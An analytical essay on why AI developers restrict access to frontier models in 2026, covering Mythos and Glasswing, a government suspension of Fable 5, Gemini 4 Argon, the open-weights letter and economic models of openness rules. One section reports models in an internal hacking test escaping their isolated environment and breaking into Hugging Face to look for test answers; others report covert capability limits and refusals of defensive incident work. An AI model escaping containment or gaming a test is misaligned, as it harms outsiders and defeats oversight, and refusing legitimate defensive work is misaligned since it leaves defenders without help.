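Until officials or independent experts can check a developer's safety claims, outsiders have to infer its reasons from what it does. They can learn little from a restriction alone because it can serve several purposes at once. If a developer lets only 50 organisations use its best model, it limits misuse, but it also keeps rivals from training on the model's answers, saves computing power and keeps a scarce product expensive. A company that cared only about safety might therefore admit the same 50 organisations as one that cared only about profit.

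Their other choices would probably differ, though.

| Reason for the restriction | Whom the developer would admit first | What it would charge | When it would admit more people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limiting misuse | Organisations that can prevent harm, such as those that maintain widely used software | Little, if the price would keep them out | When safeguards improve, or when equally dangerous models are easy to get |
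| Protecting prices | Customers willing to pay the most | As much as they will pay | When a rival offers something similar |
| Saving computing power | Customers willing to pay the most, with limits on heavy use | A high price until capacity grows | When it has more chips |
| Hindering distillation | Customers that don't build competing models | Any price | When rivals have little left to learn from the model |

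Most companies probably have more than one of these reasons. A restriction is better evidence of concern about misuse if it costs the developer money. In the first section's example, an API earned the developer 100 million a year and vetted access earned 40 million, so choosing vetted access would cost it 60 million a year. But a developer without enough chips to serve API customers might lose no revenue by restricting access.

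### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). To give defenders a head start, it offered them the model through a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

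Anthropic priced Mythos at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the partners' work, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value. If serving Mythos cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the average for Anthropic's services in the first half of 2026, honouring all the credits would cost about $15 million. Free use may also turn partners into paying customers.

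The choice of partners fits the safety explanation fairly well. Anthropic admitted Google, which builds competing models, so distillation was probably not its main worry (although Google's cloud business also sells access to Claude). Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that it would admit about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But organisations of that size also tend to have large budgets, so a company looking for the best customers might have chosen many of the same ones.

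Anthropic also said on 2 June that a general release would need safeguards that no developer had yet built. A week later, it launched Fable 5, the public version of its next Mythos-class model. The launch was consistent with the earlier statement because Fable 5 diverted requests about hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic could therefore sell Fable 5's other abilities without first solving how to tell attackers from defenders.

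A shortage of computing power could explain part of the delay. Anthropic gave that reason for limiting subscribers' use of Fable 5, and it may also have lacked the capacity to offer Mythos Preview widely in April. Others suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the risk. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried", though Sacks conceded that the warning had some truth to it.

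Anthropic has since given more people access to its Mythos models and cut the price. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply through verification programmes, and the latest version costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is 68% less than Mythos Preview.

One restriction on Fable 5 was much harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic had concealed it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. It backed down the day after the launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Slowing other people's AI research could reduce the risks of rapid progress, but it would also slow Anthropic's competitors. Users who didn't know about the limit couldn't object to it,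 and might have blamed their own methods for poor results.

### The government steps in

The US government imposed the next restrictions on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched. It ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule across a shared service, so it switched off both models for everyone.

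Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It also made an argument about marginal risk, saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were just as capable of such work.

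About 100 security specialists publicly asked the government to reverse the order, which it did in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to an older model.

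On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first be available only to customers approved by the Trump administration. There were about 20 such customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). They paid $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, but that uncertainty about the model's abilities justified stronger safeguards and a phased release. It also said that the government had asked for the limited preview and that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". Quartz (2026) reports that the administration approved a broad release, and Sol then opened to the public on 9 July.

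Both companies objected during these weeks when someone else restricted their sales. Outsiders can infer little about their motives from this, because a company would object whether it cared about customers, defenders or income. The episode makes it less plausible that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were only marketing, since the warnings helped to alarm the officials who later took its models off the market, though Anthropic may not have foreseen that in April.

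The government's reasons were no easier to check. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, without a law or oversight. A rival that gained customers while Fable 5 was unavailable would have profited from the order even if officials had acted only for security.

### Gemini 4 Argon

By autumn the government had a voluntary process for examining powerful models before release, and Google was taking part. On 30 September Google launched Gemini 4 Argon for its own staff and members of its Fairwind programme, which gives vetted security organisations access to its models. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that Fairwind has more than 650 members, over ten times as many as Project Glasswing had at launch. These users got a version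 without the usual limits on hacking tasks.

Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that releasing capabilities like those of Gemini 4 Argon safely required a phased approach. Google was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* adds that it planned to gather testers' feedback before a wider release. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that paid API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get access next.

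The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Ordinary users could get it with an AI Pro or AI Ultra subscription, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026).

Google might have used those 13 days to fix weaknesses that testers found. Defenders could have found some flaws in that time, although many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a fix. A limited launch also had commercial advantages. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 eight days earlier, and Google could publish test results showing that Argon beat it on most measures without yet having the capacity to serve everyone. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon. Its agents made one of the company's video decoders 2.7 times faster and freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in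 its data centres. Some of that work probably began before the launch, but it shows that a company can profit from a model before the public can use it.

Giving paying customers priority doesn't show why Google restricted the model either. Google might do this if it was short of chips or wanted more income, but also if it was worried about misuse, because paying customers are easier to identify and ban than anonymous users.

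### The open letter of 24 July

The argument over motives was fiercest in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and while American officials were reportedly considering banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 organisations published Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz.

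The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own models or paying leading developers' prices for every task. They said customers could also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked policymakers to fund computing power and shared research tools, to avoid premature restrictions on open models, and not to treat all distillation as theft.

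OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed the letter over the following weekend. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories, and Anthropic was not among them.

Critics saw a commercial reason. The investor Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", and Sacks accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source". The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* adds that Anthropic could claim an open-weight competitor had directly harmed its business, because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3.

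The Next Web also noticed that Anthropic had made an argument similar to the letter's six weeks earlier, in June. Anthropic and its supporters objected that restricting Fable 5 took a useful tool from defenders while equivalent abilities remained available elsewhere. Supporters of open weights say the same about banning Chinese models. As the article acknowledges, the positions are consistent if control is what matters. Anthropic could have cut off a customer who misused Fable 5, whereas nobody can withdraw Kimi K3 from people who have downloaded it. But the two cases share the marginal-risk argument, and Anthropic can't reasonably use it only for its own models.

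### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been the goal.

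Amodei's greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military domination or repression. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights. Amodei also feared misuse and loss of control, where open weights may carry more risk because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders, especially in biology, where a defence could take years.

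The statement backed three policies: tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The first two would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to support them even if Amodei had no fear of authoritarian governments, so outsiders can infer little about the company's motives from its support. The testing requirement would also apply to Anthropic.

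The reply therefore answers the charge that Anthropic wanted a ban, but not the broader suspicion that its views on safety suit its business.

### Do business models predict positions?

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's source of income can help predict its position on open-weight models. This is true of several of the largest companies. Nvidia sells chips for every kind of model, Microsoft and Amazon sell hosting, and Meta had commercial reasons to support openness. Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, didn't sign the statement of support.

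OpenAI is the clearest exception. Like Anthropic, it sells access to closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had much to lose from cheaper substitutes. Google is only a partial exception because it also has a cloud business. Neither had signed on the Friday and both had by the Monday, although their business models hadn't changed. Pressure from customers, staff or officials could have persuaded them, or each may not have wanted to be the only company that hadn't signed.

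Signing also didn't commit any signatory to publish a model, since the letter only asked policymakers to act. OpenAI could support open weights in general and keep its best model closed. Eight of Anthropic's eleven outside launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, accepted vetted access to a closed model in April and signed the letter defending open ones in July. These positions are consistent because a security company benefits from access to every good model it can get.

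The list of names contains only supporters, so it can't be used to measure how well the theory predicts. A proper test would also require data on which companies declined to sign and how each earned its money. Some signatories, such as the non-profit research group EleutherAI, also fit the theory poorly, because they have no chips or cloud services to sell.

When a company's opinion matches its source of income, the opinion may have come first. People who think publishing powerful models is dangerous are likely to found a company that keeps its models closed. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the loudest safety arguments appeared just as models became cheap and competition moved to the software built around them. But he also notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source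 AI was on "a very dangerous path", well before open models threatened Anthropic's current sales. Anthropic was already selling a closed model by then, so a commercial motive is still possible, but the early date weakens Krikorian's argument about timing.

Krikorian argues more convincingly that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and many dangerous users will never be its customers. Keeping Mythos closed doesn't stop anyone from misusing a Chinese open model. But it does prevent misuse by people who would have needed Mythos, at least until an equivalent becomes available.

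### An intrusion that began inside OpenAI

The letter appeared eight days after Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. When it made the disclosure, Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible and that the break-in happened during an internal test of their hacking skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The models got out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

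Nobody had set out to misuse the models, but much of the burden still fell on an outsider. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, while its staff worked around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. The models had also used accounts at four other services. OpenAI bore some of the burden itself by accepting slower research in return for tighter controls and shutting down the prototype. The remedies it announced in July included help with the investigation and access to its models for defence, but not compensation.

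Only OpenAI had access to the prototype, so this harm came from the most restricted option. Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but outsiders then depend on how well the company supervises its own experiments. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. GPT-5.6 Sol went on public sale, with its normal safeguards, on the day the intrusion began.

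The second harm came from another company's caution. Anthropic's commercial models Opus and Fable refused to help with much of Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, Forlini reports. Anthropic had added a stricter classifier to Fable 5 less than two weeks earlier to satisfy the government, although it isn't clear whether that classifier caused any of the refusals. Hugging Face then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to do in hours what would usually have taken days.

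Supporters of open weights quickly used the incident to argue their position. On 27 July Nvidia launched an alliance of companies to promote open models for security. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, wrote that the incident made the strongest case yet that uneven access to models was making software harder to secure. Hugging Face itself was more careful. It said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised having a capable model vetted and ready before an emergency.

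A closed model could meet part of that need. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its list of trusted security customers after the incident. If it had done so earlier, the investigators might not have needed GLM-5.2. But using an open model also let them keep the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on their own machines. A small organisation without security staff might not have known how to run GLM-5.2 or that it should apply for vetted access.

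### Blame for helping and blame for refusing

Developers face more criticism for enabling misuse than for refusing to help. A break-in has a known date and victim, and the press often reports it. When a model refuses to help a defender, the loss may be a few extra days of work or a flaw that nobody fixes, and few people hear about it. Economists have long complained of a similar imbalance in drug regulation, where the public blames regulators for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a useful one.

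Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests that contain attack code. Defenders send 990 of them and would each gain $2,000 from an answer. Attackers send the other ten and would each use an answer to cause $50,000 of harm. Answering every request would bring defenders $1.98 million and cost victims $500,000, so society would be better off than if the provider refused them all.

The provider makes a profit of $5 per answer, or $5,000 in total. If bad publicity makes it bear 4% of the harm, as in the earlier reputation example, answering costs it $20,000, for a net loss of $15,000. If it bears only 0.1% of the value that defenders lose when it refuses, refusing costs it $1,980, so it refuses everyone. It would answer only if it bore at least 0.76% of that lost value. A little more criticism of refusals could change its decision without any change in the law.

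Verification would give a better result than either choice. If the provider could recognise 600 of the defenders and answer only them, defenders would gain $1.2 million and the attackers would get nothing. The other 390 defenders would still go without help.

The political response in July was mostly about the break-in. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example. They hadn't written the bill in response to it, since their draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They would also have to report certain serious events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, but not refusals to help. The bill exempts events during structured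 testing, so OpenAI might not have had to report the intrusion that the sponsors cited.

The asymmetry isn't complete. Fortune (2026) observed that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack. Users had complained so much about Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic mentioned the complaints in its June statement. Later in the summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it to allow more harmless work. But Hugging Face is a well-known company that published a detailed account of its trouble, and Fable's unhappy users were paying customers. A hospital technician who gave up after one refusal would probably have gone unnoticed.

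A company may be too cautious because it fears blame, not only because it wants to protect prices. It may therefore keep a restriction that makes it no extra money. Outsiders might then mistake its fear of bad publicity for greed or for concern about victims.

### Observable tests of motive

Outsiders can check whether access widens as safeguards improve, whether the company gives up revenue, and whether it supports rules that would bind it. These checks are useful only to the extent that companies with different motives would behave differently. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company restricted a model mainly for safety. If 90% of companies with that motive would later widen access, and so would 80% of those protecting their revenue, seeing access widen should raise the observer's estimate only to 53%. If 50% of the first group would give up a lot of revenue, compared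 with 10% of the second, seeing the company do so should raise it from 50% to 83%.

In every 2026 case, the developer later widened access. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200, and Anthropic then opened applications to more security teams and to life scientists. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after training a new classifier, and Google opened Argon to the public after two weeks of testing. This fits the safety explanation, but safeguards improved, new chips arrived and rivals grew stronger in the same months. A company protecting its prices would also have widened access as competitors caught up.

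Outsiders would have stronger evidence of a developer's reasons if it said in advance what safeguards would be enough for a general release. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said it needed "highly robust safeguards" before a general release but set no measurable standard for them. If a company promised, for example, to release a model once independent testers had failed for a month to break its safeguards, outsiders could see whether it kept its word or found a new reason to wait.

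How developers treat older models will also help outsiders judge their motives. Moonshot's downloadable K3.1 Pro already matches Mythos 5 on some hacking tests. If further tests confirm this, limiting that level of hacking skill to verified users will prevent less misuse and protect less income, so a developer that kept the restriction anyway might mainly be trying to avoid blame.

Evidence of financial sacrifice is mixed. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners credits and requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, a policy it says hurts it with customers. Its classifiers also annoy people who pay for the model. These sacrifices are real, but the credits were small compared with Anthropic's revenue, and retained data can help catch distillation as well as misuse. The largest possible sacrifice was the income Anthropic could have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone in April, but nobody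 outside the company knows whether it had enough chips to do so.

OpenAI and Google each delayed a model's public release by 13 days, but neither delay cost enough to reveal much about the company's motives. OpenAI delayed Sol at the government's request, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would have done on its own. Google depends less on selling access to models than Anthropic does, and its staff used its model, Argon, throughout the delay.

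Anthropic's best evidence is its support for binding rules. On 12 June, while it was switching off its two best models on government orders, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Opposing such a power altogether would have been easier. The day after replying to the open letter, Amodei joined more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies in asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, although an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer.

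Other companies have mostly accepted voluntary arrangements. Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were among the executives who signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police the risks of their own systems. A company can leave a voluntary accord when it becomes inconvenient, so joining one is weaker evidence of concern for safety than supporting a law.

A company can profit from supporting a rule even when the rule binds it too. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain from an increase in its whole industry's costs if the increase hurts competitors more. Suppose mandatory testing costs every developer $50 million a year. A small open-weight developer that expected to earn $40 million would leave the market. If $80 million of business then moved to a large closed developer at little extra cost,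 that developer would gain about $30 million after paying for its own tests. Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Whether it would still favour Anthropic depends on where the threshold lies, who pays for the tests, and whether a developer can pass them with open weights.

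## What happens when governments require, reward or restrict openness?

Besides mandating testing, a government can require developers to publish their models' weights, pay them to do it, or forbid it. These rules can have very different effects, as the two invented cases from the first section show. In case A, the developer sold API access although open weights would have been better for society. In case B, it published the weights although an API would have been better. The table gives the value to society in millions a year.

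| Rule | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 150 | 70 |
| Developers must publish weights | 210 | 70 |
| Developers may not publish weights | 150 | 150 |
| The government pays 31 for publishing weights | 210 | 70 |
| The government blocks releases that would cause outsiders more than 100 of harm | 150 | 150 |
| Payment and harm limit together | 210 | 150 |

The payment works in case A because publishing the weights costs the developer 30 million a year. The harm limit works in case B because outsiders would bear 250 million of harm, compared with 60 million in case A. Together they give the best result in both cases, but only if officials can estimate the harm, which nobody has measured well. The table is also limited to changes in the form of access, but in practice a developer can respond to a rule by changing its price, documentation or licence too.

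### Why openness can fall and then rise

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyses a market with two developers and one deployer, a company that turns a model into a product for its own users. In the first period, the incumbent is the only developer in the market. It sets a fee per unit of use and decides how open to make its model. Openness here means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, such as documentation, tools, a permissive licence or downloadable weights. The deployer then decides how much effort to spend adapting the model. In the second period, a rival offers a similar model, and the deployer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

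In the paper's main example, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, and the incumbent can charge it a fee, w, of either 2.5 or 0.5 per unit. Openness, η, runs from 0 to 1.5. If the deployer puts in effort Q, it gets Q units of use and spends Q²/(1 + η) on adaptation. Its profit is (5 − w)Q − Q²/(1 + η), which is highest when Q = (5 − w)(1 + η)/2. A lower fee and greater openness both lead to more adaptation and more use.

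The first period affects the cost of adaptation in the second. The deployer has learned how the incumbent's model behaves, which divides the cost of adapting it again by 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of learning. But the tools and documentation that the incumbent published also help with the rival's model, dividing its adaptation cost by 1 + η. Both developers charge 0.5 in the second period and open their models fully, since there is no third period. The deployer therefore stays with the incumbent if kQ is at least η.

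That leaves the incumbent with three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges 2.5, opens fully and lets the deployer leave. Under Defend, it charges 2.5 but limits openness enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges only 0.5, so the deployer uses the model more, learns more about it and stays even though the model is fairly open. Applying the paper's formulas to the example gives these results:

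| Strength of learning, k | Best strategy for the incumbent | First-period fee | Openness | Effort, period 1 | Effort, period 2 | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.50 | 56.4 |
| 0.24 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.89 | 12.23 | 133.8 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | 158.7 |

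When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by being very closed, so it earns more by charging the high fee and losing the deployer (Harvest). At k = 0.2, Defend becomes slightly more profitable. The incumbent cuts openness to 0.33, where kQ is also 0.33, which is just low enough to keep the deployer. It earns 7.92 over the two periods, against 7.81 from Harvest, so it gains 0.11 while society loses almost 98.

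As learning (k) gets stronger, the incumbent can open its model more without losing the deployer. Above about k = 0.237, it gives up the high first-period fee because the extra use will bring in more income later, and openness jumps to over 1.1. Overall, openness falls and then rises as k increases.

### When a mandate raises the fee

If a government requires full openness, the incumbent in this example can no longer keep the deployer, so it charges 2.5 in the first period. An incumbent that had chosen Harvest changes nothing. One that had chosen Defend was already charging the high fee and must now open its model, so adaptation rises in both periods. At k = 0.2, welfare rises from 56.4 to 154.2.

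A mandate can reduce welfare when the incumbent would otherwise have chosen Dominate, because the incumbent then abandons its low fee. At k = 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13 even though the model is more open. Easier switching raises second-period effort only from 13.55 to 14.06. Welfare falls from 158.7 to 154.2, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. At k = 0.24, the fee rises by the same amount, but the incumbent would have been less open without the mandate, so the mandate adds more in the second period and welfare rises from 133.8 to 154.2.

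With these values, the mandate lowers welfare only if k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the analysis covers. If k is between 0.192 and 0.257, the mandate raises welfare, often by much more than the loss in the higher range. The trap is also easy to remove. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25 and k = 0.26, the mandate lowers welfare if the deployer has no other running costs, but raises it if computing costs 0.25 per unit of use. In the main example, the trap disappears if experience with the incumbent's model helps even slightly with the rival's (a learning rate of about 0.005).

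More fundamentally, Xu and colleagues leave out rival hosts and deployers that run models themselves. This omission is reasonable for a rule that makes closed developers publish better documentation. But if a mandate required downloadable weights under a permissive licence, other companies could host the same model, as sixteen did with DeepSeek-V3, and the incumbent might be unable to charge 2.5. Such a mandate might instead discourage developers from training models, which the analysis assumes already exist.

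### When a subsidy leaves the customer paying more

The government could instead refund the deployer 0.5 for each unit of use. Xu and colleagues illustrate this subsidy with a low fee of 0.8 and the other values unchanged. Without the subsidy, an incumbent at k = 0.185 would choose Dominate, with a fee of 0.8 and openness of 0.64. The subsidy increases use, and each extra unit earns more at the high fee, so the incumbent switches to Defend. It charges 2.5 in the first period and cuts openness to 0.38. The deployer pays 2.0 after the refund, compared with 0.8 without the subsidy, and its first-period effort falls from 3.43 to 2.08. Welfare falls even before subtracting the cost of the subsidy.

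This happens only when k is between about 0.180 and 0.187. When k is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the same subsidy moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest. Both developers, the deployer and consumers then gain, but taxpayers pay for the subsidy. If a government required subsidised developers to hold down their fees, they might cut openness instead, and if it required only openness, they could raise their fees. It would probably need conditions on both fees and openness, but Xu and colleagues don't test whether those would work.

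### Deciding what counts as open source

Governments have more often rewarded openness with lighter regulation than required it. They then have to decide how open a model must be to qualify. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a regulator that sets a threshold on a scale from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). A developer whose model falls below the threshold pays a penalty, which may just be the cost of following rules that exempt open models. The developer bargains with a specialist over how to divide their income and chooses how open to make the model. The specialist then decides how much to improve it. Openness makes the model cheaper to improve, but the developer gives up fees in return for less direct rewards, such as a better reputation.

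A stricter definition of open source can produce less openness. Suppose that becoming fully open would cost a developer a net 100 million, that partial openness would cost proportionately less, and that the developer must pay a penalty unless its model is open enough to qualify as open source. If the threshold is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is fully open, qualifying costs 60 million. A developer facing a 70 million penalty would open its model to exactly 0.6, while one facing a 40 million penalty would stay closed and pay. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would make qualifying cost 80 million, so the developer facing a 70 million penalty would stay closed too.

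In the paper's notation, the break-even penalty is θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁], where θ is the threshold, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work, δ is the developer's share of the income from a closed model, ε is the reputational gain from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. Better performance usually means more income to lose, so a penalty that persuades the developer of a weak model to open it may not persuade the developer of a strong one.

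Qiu and colleagues find three kinds of outcome. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer stays closed and both companies lose, and in extreme cases the developer withdraws from the market. If the model is weak, regulation can make both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements create enough extra income and the penalty changes the bargain to give the developer a larger share of that income. If the model is strong, regulation can still encourage the specialist to improve it, but at the developer's expense.

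### The European exemptions

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

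The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that many. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems against attack, whether or not they publish the weights.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires permission above a certain number of users, as Llama's did. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model, although it can sell optional services alongside it.

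Qiu and colleagues' analysis suggests that these exemptions won't persuade a leading closed developer to open its best model. The developer would lose billions in income to avoid some documentation, and a model above the computing threshold wouldn't be exempt anyway. The exemption is more likely to affect a developer that already publishes smaller models and could qualify by removing a restriction from its licence. For other open developers, it mainly reduces the cost of releases they would have made anyway. That helps small developers survive, and the computing threshold excludes the models most likely to cause serious harm.

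### Neither analysis counts misuse

Xu and colleagues measure welfare by adding the profits of the developers and the deployer to consumers' gains. Qiu and colleagues consider only the developer and the specialist, and acknowledge that a regulator would also need to consider safety. In their analysis, developers pay more for risk management when they open a model, but the analysis includes no harm to anyone outside the two companies.

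Their predictions about prices and openness may still be right, because developers bear so little of the harm from misuse that it hardly affects their choices. Their conclusions about welfare are reliable only if a rule leaves harm to outsiders about the same. In the example with k = 0.24, the mandate raised welfare by about 20, so it would make society worse off if full openness added more than about 20 in misuse harm. At k = 0.2, the added harm would have to exceed 98.

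Both analyses also put different kinds of openness on one scale, although publishing a tool for testing a model helps a criminal much less than publishing weights whose safeguards anyone can remove. A government that wants more competition could therefore get some of the benefit of openness at little risk by requiring documentation and compatible formats, which would also help customers switch.

### Paying for open models

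Public funding is meant to support work that benefits society in ways private developers can't profit from. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to help the non-profit Allen Institute for AI build open models for science. The next month, Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with open weights and documented training data from more than 1,000 languages. The EU's AI Factories programme gives developers access to public supercomputers but doesn't require them to release what they build.

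This money does the most good when it funds work that companies have little reason to do, such as supporting neglected languages or releasing training data that other researchers can inspect. It does much less good if it pays for a copy of a model that Alibaba already gives away. Part of the apparent benefit would then come from other suppliers' lost profits, as in the hosting example.

A government could also buy an existing model and release it. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments do something similar with patents on medicines, using auctions to estimate what the patents were worth. He noted that the French government bought the rights to an early form of photography in 1839 and made it free to use. In case A, a buyout would cost at least 30 million a year and add 60 million in value.

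AI models may suit this approach because they lose commercial value quickly. A developer that earned 100 million from a model in its first year and expected 20 million in its second would accept far less for it after a year than at launch. By then, the government would also know more about misuse. Users would get an older model, but it could still be adequate for most of what they do.

Payments don't reduce misuse, and a government that paid per download might encourage the releases that do the most harm. Liability discourages harm but also discourages useful releases. Officials would therefore need some way to assess a model before paying for its release.

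### Testing before release

A rule that requires testing before release addresses the harm to outsiders while the developer can still decide against release. In an earlier example, a release had benefits of 100 and was equally likely to cause harm of 20 or 200, so releasing the model untested was worth −10 on average. If a test gives the right answer with probability q, and the developer releases the model only when it passes, the average value is 90q − 50. That value is 31 if the test is right 90% of the time, but only 4 if it is right 60% of the time. If the test is right less than about 56% of the time, society would do better to withhold the model without testing it.

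Amodei and others want to apply such tests to open and closed models alike. That makes sense if both have to meet the same limit on expected harm, but the tests should differ. For a closed model, a tester should check the whole service, including its classifiers and how quickly the provider bans people who misuse it. For open weights, the tester should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and retrain the model, as OpenAI did when it assessed gpt-oss. An open model would then often fail where an equally capable closed one passed. This would reflect a real difference in control, though developers of open models would call it unfair.

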